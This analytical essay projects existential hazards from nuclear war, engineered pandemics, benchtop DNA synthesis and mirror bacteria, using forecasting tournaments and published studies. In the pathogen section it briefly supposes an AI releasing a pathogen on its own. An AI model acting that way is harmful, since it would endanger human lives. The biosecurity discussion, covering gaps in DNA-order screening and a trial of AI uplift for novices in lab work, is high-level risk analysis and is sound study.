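The tournament has no forecasts for dates before 2100 of extinction caused by a pathogen, the hazard whose change over time matters most. Its funders worried that discussing how a pathogen might cause extinction would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers moved the question from the main contest to surveys before and after it. In the results Williams reported with the institute, the median estimate for natural and engineered pathogens together was 1.01 percent among biorisk experts and 0.012 percent among superforecasters. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone is 3.3 percent, but it covers a slightly longer period and a broader kind of catastrophe.

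Here too, the estimator has to assume how the hazard changes over time. If the experts' 1.01 percent is spread evenly, the hazard is 130 in a million a year, and a delay from 2030 to 2035 would expose the world to a risk of about 0.065 percent. If the hazard instead doubles every twenty years, the same total gives about 25 in a million a year at the start and 0.018 percent for the delay. The superforecasters' total gives less than 0.001 percent for the delay under either assumption. So the disagreement about the level, a factor of more than eighty, is much larger than the disagreement about the trend.

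That disagreement is odd, because the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks or bioweapons use. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. If the experts were counting AI, part of their 1 percent is AI risk.

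### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Of the fourteen biorisk experts who began, only seven completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about such risks is common. Williams therefore warns against treating these experts as a fair sample of their field.

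*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists stayed more pessimistic than the superforecasters after four months of discussion, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. Results so far don't show which group to trust either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) checks the 38 questions with known answers and finds almost no correlation between accuracy on them and views on long-term risk.

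Both groups also badly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Their dates for other dangers that depend on fast-moving technology may likewise be too late. A newer survey, Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, reports that experts put the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent, but an estimate for a single date cannot correct how the earlier forecasts spread nuclear risk over the years.

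The choice of average matters more than any of the trends. For nuclear extinction by 2100, the median across all tournament participants, excluding those who answered exactly zero, corresponds to 13 in a million a year. The mean corresponds to 208, because a few people gave very high answers. Someone who thinks every forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since the expected harm from a delay depends on the high answers as well as the typical ones. But a handful of careless entries can dominate a mean, and one participant remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Such mistakes barely affect the median, but it also ignores anyone who has a good reason to be alarmed.

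## Projecting the hazard from nuclear weapons

The existential hazard from nuclear weapons in any year is the chance that a large nuclear war starts that year multiplied by the chance that such a war is an existential catastrophe (its severity). If the chance of war is 0.15 percent and the severity is 1 percent, the hazard is 0.0015 percent, or 15 in a million. Both numbers must use the same definition of "large". Multiplying the chance of a war that kills ten million people by the severity of one that kills a billion would overstate the hazard.

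The chance of nuclear war can rise while its average severity falls. In 2024 the United States finished making the B61-12, a guided bomb accurate enough to destroy its target with a smaller explosion and less fallout. A war fought with such bombs would burn fewer cities, but leaders may be more willing to use them. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) relays an NBC report that the Pentagon is working on a strategy that gives more weight to short-range weapons. Similarly, a new nuclear state with fifty warheads makes an extra war possible, but a war fought with fifty warheads is much less likely to end civilisation than one between Russia and the United States, so the average severity falls.

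### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. That is a fall of more than 80 percent.

Severity fell too, but probably by much less. The first thousand or so warheads in an all-out war would destroy most large cities, and many of the rest would hit missile silos or places already in ruins. In 2007 the climate scientists Robock, Oman and Stenchikov modelled a war fought with the arsenals of that time, which had already shrunk by more than half. They assumed the fires would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found the world would cool by 7 to 8 degrees Celsius, more than in the last ice age. If they are right, the cuts since the 1980s have not removed the worst outcome.

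The number of warheads is an even poorer guide to the chance of war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many historians consider the closest the world has come to nuclear war, happened when the stockpile was less than half its later peak. In 1983, close to the peak, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1995, after years of cuts, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. The end of the Cold War probably lowered the chance of war by ending the US-Soviet rivalry, and that change also made the cuts possible. Meanwhile, Pakistan held its first nuclear test in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, creating risks of nuclear war that did not exist in 1986.

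Expert forecasts did not fall with the stockpile either. Pax Sapiens lists an earlier survey from 1997, in which eleven nuclear experts gave a median 29 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years, or about 0.7 percent a year. In another from 2005, 79 security specialists gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. The questions differ too much to show a rising trend. No attack came in those ten years, but that is weak evidence that the specialists were wrong, because they had put the chance of no attack at 80 percent.

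A projection made in 1986 by extending the growth in warheads would have shown the hazard rising, and would not have accounted for the collapse of the Soviet Union five years later.

### Arsenals in 2026

The most detailed current figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of the world's 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 are available for military use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 are deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those are on high alert. A count for the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) has the same totals but only 3,912 deployed warheads.

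The difference of 100 equals the increase in deployed warheads that SIPRI reports for all of 2025. SIPRI attributes most of that increase to a new assessment of Russian deployments, so a good part of it may have happened earlier. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. By SIPRI's figures it rose by 131, but 91 of these are Russian and come largely from the reassessment. China added 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each. The total stockpile is still shrinking because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, but this hardly changes the severity of a war because retired warheads would play little part in one.

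China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though Kristensen and Korda expect its stock of warheads to remain much smaller than theirs. The growth would make a war between China and the United States more severe, but its effect on the chance of war is disputed. A force that could survive an attack gives China's leaders less reason to fire early in a crisis, but it might also make them more willing to risk a war over Taiwan.

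New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted these in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine prevented their return (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which ended in August. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. Negotiations still had not begun at the end of September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin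 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. President Trump wants China included, and said in October that he was ready to discuss cuts with Putin and Xi at a summit in Shenzhen in November. China says it is too early for it to join because its arsenal is so much smaller, and Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account.

Without the limits, both countries could quickly deploy more warheads by taking them out of storage. The United States has about 1,830 strategic warheads in reserve and Russia about 810. Loading all of them would raise the world's deployed total from about 4,000 to about 6,650. Both countries could put more warheads on each missile, and the United States could also bring empty launchers back into use (Washington Times, 2026). Building new missiles would take much longer. America's Sentinel missile is at least four years late, and Russia's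 Sarmat is more than eight years late.

More deployed warheads would make a war between Russia and the United States somewhat more severe, though the effect would diminish sharply once the cities were destroyed. The larger concern may be that they would make war more likely. Each American land-based missile now carries one warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy one. If each missile carried three, a single hit would destroy three. Kristensen and Korda explain that this may pressure leaders to launch first in a crisis, before they lose their weapons.

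The end of New START without a successor should add little to a forecast that already treated it as likely. In the 2024 Pax Sapiens survey, 25 experts considered a successor to the treaty. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, but gave it only a 20 percent chance of happening. If the overall risk was 5 percent, these answers imply a risk of 4 percent with a successor and 5.25 percent without one. Learning that there will be no successor should therefore raise the forecast by only a twentieth.

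As of the start of 2026, the last announced nuclear explosion was North Korea's in 2017. The tests that Kristensen and Korda describe for 2025 were of delivery systems, including a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile that Moscow says flew 14,000 kilometres. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered American testing to resume, but his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A return to explosive tests could help states design new weapons and would worsen relations, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe looks small. In 2024, the median expert thought that ratification of the global test ban by every nuclear state would lower that risk by 10 percent, and the median participant would not change the forecast after another North Korean test.

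There are still nine nuclear-armed states. In 2024 the experts gave Iran a 25 percent chance of acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2030, and said this would raise the risk of catastrophe by about half. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, so the experts' answers about Iran deserve some weight. Israeli and American forces bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, which may have delayed a bomb while giving Iran's leaders more reason to want one. Britain and France also plan to enlarge their arsenals. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and France has stopped publishing its numbers.

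### Three rivals, early warning and missile defence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each aim for rough equality with the other. Three rivals cannot each match the other two combined. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China together, no set of numbers satisfies both unless China has none. A race can therefore continue even if all three governments want only to be safe. Biden administration officials signalled that they might load some or all of the reserve warheads in response to Russia and China, but they never did.

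Other analysts doubt that any country needs to match a rival's warhead numbers. They argue that the certainty that enough weapons would survive to retaliate is what deters an attack. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no nuclear state other than Russia and the United States sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads. If governments accepted this argument, three-way rivalry would add little to the hazard. If they instead try to match their rivals' numbers, arsenals will grow, which would make a war more severe and perhaps more likely.

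China is also building an early-warning system. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, so China could fire back before the incoming warheads land. This makes a surprise attack on China less attractive, which lowers the chance of war, but it also means that a false alarm could start one. China used to keep nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so a false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes. Its leaders may soon have to make the kind of decision that Petrov's superiors faced. China seems to want two independent kinds of sensor, satellites and ground radar, to confirm an attack, as Russia and the United States do. This reduces the danger of a false alarm but does not remove it.

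Missile defence raises a similar dispute. Supporters of systems such as the Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, argue that interceptors could stop a few missiles fired by North Korea or launched by accident, and so make a small war less deadly. Opponents argue that an adversary will add weapons until it is sure of getting through. There is some historical evidence for this. The START II treaty of 1993 would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads, but Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. Russia and China have since developed gliding warheads that can change course in flight, and Russia is working on a nuclear-armed torpedo. Defences against a large arsenal seem more likely to lead an adversary to build more warheads than to reduce the number that get through.

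### What forecasters expect

In the largest survey of the chance of nuclear war, Pax Sapiens and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts needed at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Participants completed one questionnaire on possible causes between March and May 2024 and another on policies between June and August, spending a median of nine hours on the two.

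The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, these estimates come to about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the experts said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 18.5 percent or more. Participants with low estimates stressed that deterrence had held since 1945, and some argued that killing ten million people would require a large exchange aimed at cities. Those with high estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control.

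Skill at predicting other experts' answers did not settle whose forecasts were right. The experts who were worst at guessing their colleagues' median forecast of catastrophe had a median forecast of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for those who were best. But experts who were better at guessing colleagues' views on particular events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. Few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, where several of the possible wars would be fought.

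The superforecasters' answers also conflict with those from the 2022 tournament. The 2022 superforecasters implied a chance of about 0.06 percent a year that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The 2024 group gave only 0.05 percent a year for a war that kills ten million. Any war that kills 800 million also kills ten million, so the forecasts can't both be right. An estimate of the chance of war based on either survey could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

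Participants also estimated how much particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people in a year before 2030, and thought it would triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance and thought it would multiply the risk by 2.3. The Taiwan figures imply that about 57 percent of the total risk lies in futures in which China invades, and that the overall 5 percent risk of catastrophe falls to about 2.8 percent if it does not. This split is rough because it is calculated from medians and only 36 experts gave the multiplier. The overall forecast already averages over futures with and without a crisis, so adding the risk from a possible Taiwan war would count it twice.

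Six policies that participants considered together were:

- a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states
- reviews by each nuclear state of how it might launch by accident or mistake
- ratification of the test ban by all nuclear states
- a treaty to end production of material for bombs
- an end to the American president's sole authority to launch
- limits on risky uses of AI in nuclear command systems

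The median expert thought the whole package would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 42 percent. The experts thought the crisis network alone would cut it by 25 percent but had only a 15 percent chance of being adopted, so its expected reduction is about 4 percent. A projection that halves the risk assumes that governments will adopt the whole package, which the participants considered very unlikely. All six policies mainly change the chance of war, since even a perfect hotline would not help people survive after cities had been hit.

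### Soot, famine and extinction

Pax Sapiens notes that the survey did not explore catastrophes larger than ten million deaths. The severity of a nuclear war depends mostly on what would happen to food supplies afterward. Burning cities produce soot. If the heat of the fires carries it into the stratosphere, above the rain, it can cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight for years and ruining harvests around the world.

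In *Nature Food* in 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow a nuclear war, assuming that countries would stop trading food. If a war between India and Pakistan using about a hundred small weapons produced 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. If a war between Russia and the United States produced 150 million tonnes, the number would exceed five billion.

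Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise that far. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a hundred small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, leaving little effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulated district held too little fuel to produce a firestorm. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect on the climate depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains, because the smoke stays low when there is little fuel but climbs and cools the world when there is a lot. The dispute is therefore partly about how densely built and flammable modern cities are, which researchers could measure.

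The studies that find less soot are more reassuring about a regional war than about a war between the largest powers. The Los Alamos team modelled weapons of 15 kilotons. Most American and Russian strategic warheads have yields between 90 and 800 kilotons, and each could set fire to a much larger area. But many would hit silos and bases far from cities, where less would burn.

Even in the worst of these estimates, more than a billion people survive. Survivors would be concentrated in places where the cooling was mildest or food was plentiful, such as Australia and New Zealand. In *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson found that several islands could probably feed their people through a nuclear winter. For a nuclear war to cause extinction, the famine would have to reach all of these places, and people there would have to fail to adapt for years. The other existential outcome is a collapse from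 which the survivors never recover.

Severity can be written as the product of three fractions. If three in ten wars that kill ten million people become all-out wars between major powers, a third of those cause a severe nuclear winter, and a tenth of such winters end in extinction or permanent collapse, then severity is 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.1, or about 1 percent. Experts in the 2024 survey divided the probability of a catastrophe fairly evenly among wars involving Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Many of these wars would involve too few warheads to cause extinction or permanent collapse.

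### Misreading warhead counts and crises

Existential hazard need not change in proportion to the number of warheads or the level of tension. Beyond the first thousand or two, extra warheads add little to the severity of a war, and their effect on the chance of war depends on how they are deployed. Moving a hundred warheads onto vulnerable missiles may matter more than dismantling a thousand retired ones. The stockpile has fallen by more than 80 percent since the mid-1980s, and the number of usable warheads rose by 1.4 percent in 2025, but neither figure measures the change in existential hazard.

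A crisis raises the chance of war, but its effect on existential hazard depends on which war becomes more likely. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war is 0.15 percent a year with a severity of 1 percent, and worsening relations between India and Pakistan add 0.05 percentage points. The chance of war rises by a third. But if a war between those two states has a severity of 0.1 percent, the existential hazard rises by only about 3 percent, from 15 to 15.5 in a million a year. The same increase in the chance of a war between Russia and NATO, with a severity of 3 percent, would double the hazard.

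In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades. Indian aircraft and missiles struck bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional, which is some evidence that leaders can control such a crisis. However, Kristensen and Korda consider rapid escalation a lasting danger.

### Three paths for 2027 to 2047

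The paths below run from the start of 2027 to the start of 2047. The chance of war means the chance of a war that kills at least ten million people. Both this chance and severity change in a straight line between the dates. The levels come from the 2024 survey, and the severity figures are judgments.

| Path | Chance of war, % a year | Severity, % | Hazard in 2027, per million | In 2037 | In 2047 | Twenty-year total, % |
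|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 falling to 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0016 |
| Central | 0.15 rising to 0.20 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 0.035 |
| High | 0.25 rising to 1.0 | 3 rising to 6 | 75 | 280 | 600 | 0.60 |

The low path starts from the superforecasters' median and assumes that governments gradually adopt measures as effective as the six-policy package. It also assumes that one in five large nuclear wars becomes all-out, one in five all-out wars causes a severe nuclear winter, and one in twenty such winters is existential.

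The central path starts midway between the two groups' medians. In this path, Russia and the United States fail to replace New START but load only some of their reserve warheads, China's arsenal keeps growing, and no two major powers fight each other directly. The chance of war rises by a third because rivalry among the three countries and new early-warning systems make mistakes more likely. Severity stays at 1 percent because larger arsenals raise it about as much as the growing share of possible wars between smaller powers lowers it.

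On the high path, the chance of war starts at the experts' median and rises to 1 percent a year, the rate implied by the quarter of experts who gave the highest answers. That rate would fit a world with a war over Taiwan, several new nuclear states and a full return of warheads from storage. On this path, half of large wars are all-out, and three in five of those cause a severe nuclear winter. The share of these winters that are existential rises from one in ten to one in five, as wars become more likely to release bioweapons or destroy the means of recovery.

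Ord's estimate for nuclear war, about 10 in a million a year, is just below the central path. Even the high path stays below the customary figure of 0.1 percent (1,000 in a million) a year, so nuclear war alone doesn't justify it.

The high path starts at 75 times the hazard of the low path, and over a delay of a year or two little else affects the total. Over twenty years, the trend matters most on the high path, where a constant hazard of 75 in a million a year would give a total of 0.15 percent instead of 0.60. Giving the central path half the weight and the other two a quarter each produces an expected total of 0.17 percent, nearly 90 percent of which comes from the high path. Using only the central path would give about a fifth of that total.

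For a delay from 2030 to 2035, the nuclear hazard totals 0.0005 percent on the low path, 0.008 percent on the central path and 0.09 percent on the high path. If safe AI would remove 30 percent of that hazard, the delay adds about 0.0025 percentage points of existential risk on the central path and 0.026 on the high path.

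## Projecting the hazard from wider access to biotechnology

Nine governments control all the world's nuclear weapons, and a tenth would need years of work and a large industry to build its own. Many more people could one day cause a pandemic, because the skills and equipment involved are mostly those that laboratories use to make vaccines and improve crops. As biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use, the number of people who could misuse it grows.

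The yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is roughly the number of people able to cause one, times the chance that any one of them tries that year, times the chance that an attempt works. Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause one, each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, and half the attempts work. The chance of a deliberate pandemic is then 0.05 percent a year. If better tools raise the number of able people to 50,000 and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 0.25 percent. These figures are invented, since nobody has counted how many people could cause a pandemic or how many would try.

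Wider access would probably also change the average risk from each person capable of a biological attack, though it is unclear in which direction. Most people with that ability today have spent years in universities and supervised laboratories, where colleagues might notice odd behaviour and a career is at stake. People who gained the ability without that training might be more willing to try, in which case the chance of an attack would grow faster than the number of capable people. They would also be less skilled, so more of their attempts would fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, yet its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed.

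Wider access to biotechnology affects only part of the pandemic hazard. Governments that want biological weapons can already hire experts and equip laboratories, so cheaper tools expand their options much less than those of individuals and small groups. Accidents depend on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how careful they are. A projection should therefore treat state programmes, accidents, and attacks by individuals and small groups separately, with the hazard from individuals and small groups growing fastest.

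### Making DNA at the laboratory bench

DNA synthesis means building DNA from a written sequence instead of copying it from a living thing. The sequence is written in four letters, which stand for chemical units called bases. DNA in cells usually has two matching strands, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA normally order it from a company. Before filling an order, most of these companies check whether the sequence matches a known pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

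A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA to order in the user's own laboratory. This saves waiting for a delivery and lets a drug company keep a promising sequence to itself, but it also bypasses any check that a DNA company would have made on the order. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) warned in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report for the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, that the machines could move DNA production away from the central companies and their safeguards. Manufacturers can build the same checks into their machines, but in 2023 only some did, and no government had issued formal guidelines. Some DNA companies don't check their orders either, so the machines would widen an existing gap in oversight.

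The size of the effect depends on the length of DNA the machines can make. Most viral genomes are longer than 10,000 base pairs, and bacterial genomes exceed a million. A machine that makes only short fragments saves a skilled laboratory some time but leaves an unskilled user with nearly all the work.

### How the forecasts have fared

Two published forecasts estimate when benchtop DNA synthesizers will be able to make longer DNA. Carter and colleagues interviewed more than thirty experts, many from companies that make the machines. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, asked forecasters from Metaculus and published their combined answers in *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). Brackets in the table show the middle 50% of the forecasters' probability distribution.

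| Forecast | Length machines could make then | 5,000 base pairs | 10,000 base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, May 2023 | 200 bases | 2025 to 2028 | 2028 to 2033 |
| IFP, December 2024 | 120 bases | September 2028 (August 2027 to May 2030) | July 2030 (July 2028 to January 2033) |

The later forecast starts from a shorter length, probably because the two groups looked at different machines and counted differently, rather than because the technology got worse. Carter and colleagues called it "very likely" that machines would reach 5,000 within the dates they forecast, but said only that machines might reach 10,000.

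The earliest date in the NTI forecast for machines that make 5,000 base pairs, May 2025, was too early. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written after August 2025, still puts the newest enzyme-based machines at up to 120 base pairs. Reaching 5,000 by May 2028, the last date in the NTI range, would take a roughly fortyfold increase in under three years. The IFP forecast has a later middle date, and its range starts in August 2027, so it is too soon to tell whether that forecast is early or late.

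The Arms Control Association's figure is about a year old, and a machine that went on sale during 2026 may have exceeded it. Two companies were already promising "gene-length" synthesis in 2024. A current estimate should use the longest double-stranded DNA that a machine on sale makes reliably and without further work by hand, because promises to investors are weak evidence of reliability or automation. If that length is still a few hundred base pairs, the last date in the NTI forecast will probably prove too early as well, and the IFP median will start to look optimistic.

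Greater capability alone would not make the machines widespread. The IFP forecasters expected the cheapest machine able to make 5,000 base pairs to cost about $190,000 in 2030, with about 54 such machines sold worldwide by then. They were very unsure about sales, giving a one-in-four chance of fewer than 11 and the same chance of more than 172. Established companies already sell DNA at close to what it costs them, and sometimes below. They can also adopt the same advances in chemistry and automation, so a laboratory has little reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a machine unless it values speed or secrecy highly.

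If these forecasts are roughly right, benchtop machines will hardly change, before 2030, the number of people able to cause a pandemic. The first fifty machines would go to established laboratories whose staff can order DNA anyway. Their effect over a long delay depends on whether prices fall after that, as they have for ordered DNA, and whether the safeguards spread along with the machines. Export controls were the only rules that governments applied consistently to the machines in 2025, and they don't cover domestic sales.

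### What a synthesizer leaves undone

Having the DNA is an early step. According to Carter and colleagues, a malicious user would still have to assemble a complete genome, turn it into a working pathogen, and, to cause a worse outbreak than natural pathogens do, successfully alter its properties. The Arms Control Association also concludes that making a biological weapon still takes extensive expertise, even with the newest tools. But Carter and colleagues report that some security experts expect these hurdles to keep falling over the next ten to twenty years, the period a long delay would cover.

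*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that measured how hard the practical work is for beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had safety training and a list of objectives, but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with every AI tool blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the day.

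Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the group with AI (5.2 percent). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12 percent for the internet-only group, and the researchers had planned the trial around 18.8 percent. The practical barrier was therefore probably higher than people who knew the field expected. But with so few successes, the true rate for the internet-only group could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 percent, so the 12 percent forecast may have been right.

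The core tasks varied widely in difficulty. In the internet-only group, 55 percent learned to keep human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because students usually learn it from a mentor in the lab. Nearly everyone failed the other two core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hands-on skill is evidently not always the obstacle that biologists assume, and people can learn some of it from free videos.

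The 6.6 percent figure overstates what a beginner could do outside the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. They warn against concluding that their successful participants could set up a laboratory or complete a real project of this kind on their own.

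In other ways, the trial made the work harder than it would be for a determined person. Participants had 156 hours in total, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Someone with a grievance might spend three years on it, earn a degree or recruit a friend who had one. The trial also did not test people with real training, who make up nearly all of those able to cause a pandemic today. For a projection, it mainly shows that access to information does not make many novices capable within a few months, so the number of capable people probably grows slowly until equipment takes over more of the handwork.

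The comparison between the groups is less useful for estimating the background hazard, because AI's help to would-be attackers is itself a danger from AI. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI companies have released much stronger models since the study. The paths at the end of this section include help from models that people can already use, which would remain available during a delay in advanced AI, but exclude any additional help from more capable models.

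*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports experts' estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, first as things stood and then supposing that AI enabled 10 percent or 50 percent of non-experts to make a virus. The estimates were higher in both AI scenarios. The 10 percent scenario would be a much bigger change than a comparison with the 6.6 percent success rate of the trial's internet-only group suggests, because participants in the trial had a ready-made laboratory.

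### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist, would use left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that they cannot evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot flip all of a cell's molecules at once. The hazard from mirror bacteria is therefore zero today and will stay zero unless somebody makes them in a laboratory.

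In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their reasoning. Immune systems recognise germs largely by shape and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it than ordinary bacteria can, but a sufficiently robust one might still thrive after escaping. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Mirror Life* notes that a mirror bacterium could also behave as an invasive species and infect a large fraction of the world's plants and animals.

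Several people who signed the warning had once regarded creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal of their own research. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the biologist George Church told *WIRED* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect us, and he has since signed the warning. When researchers with reason to want a project conclude that nobody should attempt it, their judgment deserves more weight than an outsider's. Even so, their case rests on known biology and experiments with mirror molecules, because no mirror organism exists to test.

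Some specialists question how certain the warning sounds. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes a member who thought the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a germ harmful, and the many existing drugs that might work. At a Geneva debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher worried that public accounts went beyond the evidence, and argued for a few narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping global regime. These objections mainly concern what would happen after somebody made a mirror bacterium, and they don't change the estimated probability that somebody will make one.

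The published lead times have been fairly steady. The 2024 warning put the capability at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also estimated at least ten years, but thought that focus, money and technical innovation could shorten the wait. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The earliest plausible date has therefore moved from about 2034 to about 2036. These estimates are probably not independent, however, since later writers draw on the 2024 report.

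Work that would bring mirror bacteria closer continues for other reasons. Single mirror molecules can make long-lasting drugs, and they carry little risk because they cannot reproduce. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and researchers writing for Think Global Health note that their progress could one day provide a blueprint for a mirror cell. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that workshop participants still described an artificial cell as a significant technical challenge. Artificial intelligence is also bringing mirror life closer, according to The Straits Times. A slowdown that covered AI tools for biology might therefore delay when mirror bacteria become possible, and the hazard would start later than it would without the slowdown.

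### Who might create them

A long lead time matters less if nobody intends to use the capability. The Think Global Health writers believe that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, and they know of no scientist who still has that goal. This response to a warning less than two years old makes the yearly chance of creation much lower than the technology alone would imply.

Scientific bodies have since tried to make this restraint last. A statement at the 2025 Asilomar conference on biotechnology said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026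 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international limits well before mirror life becomes possible. BBC Science Focus quotes the board as saying that the ability to develop it is growing.

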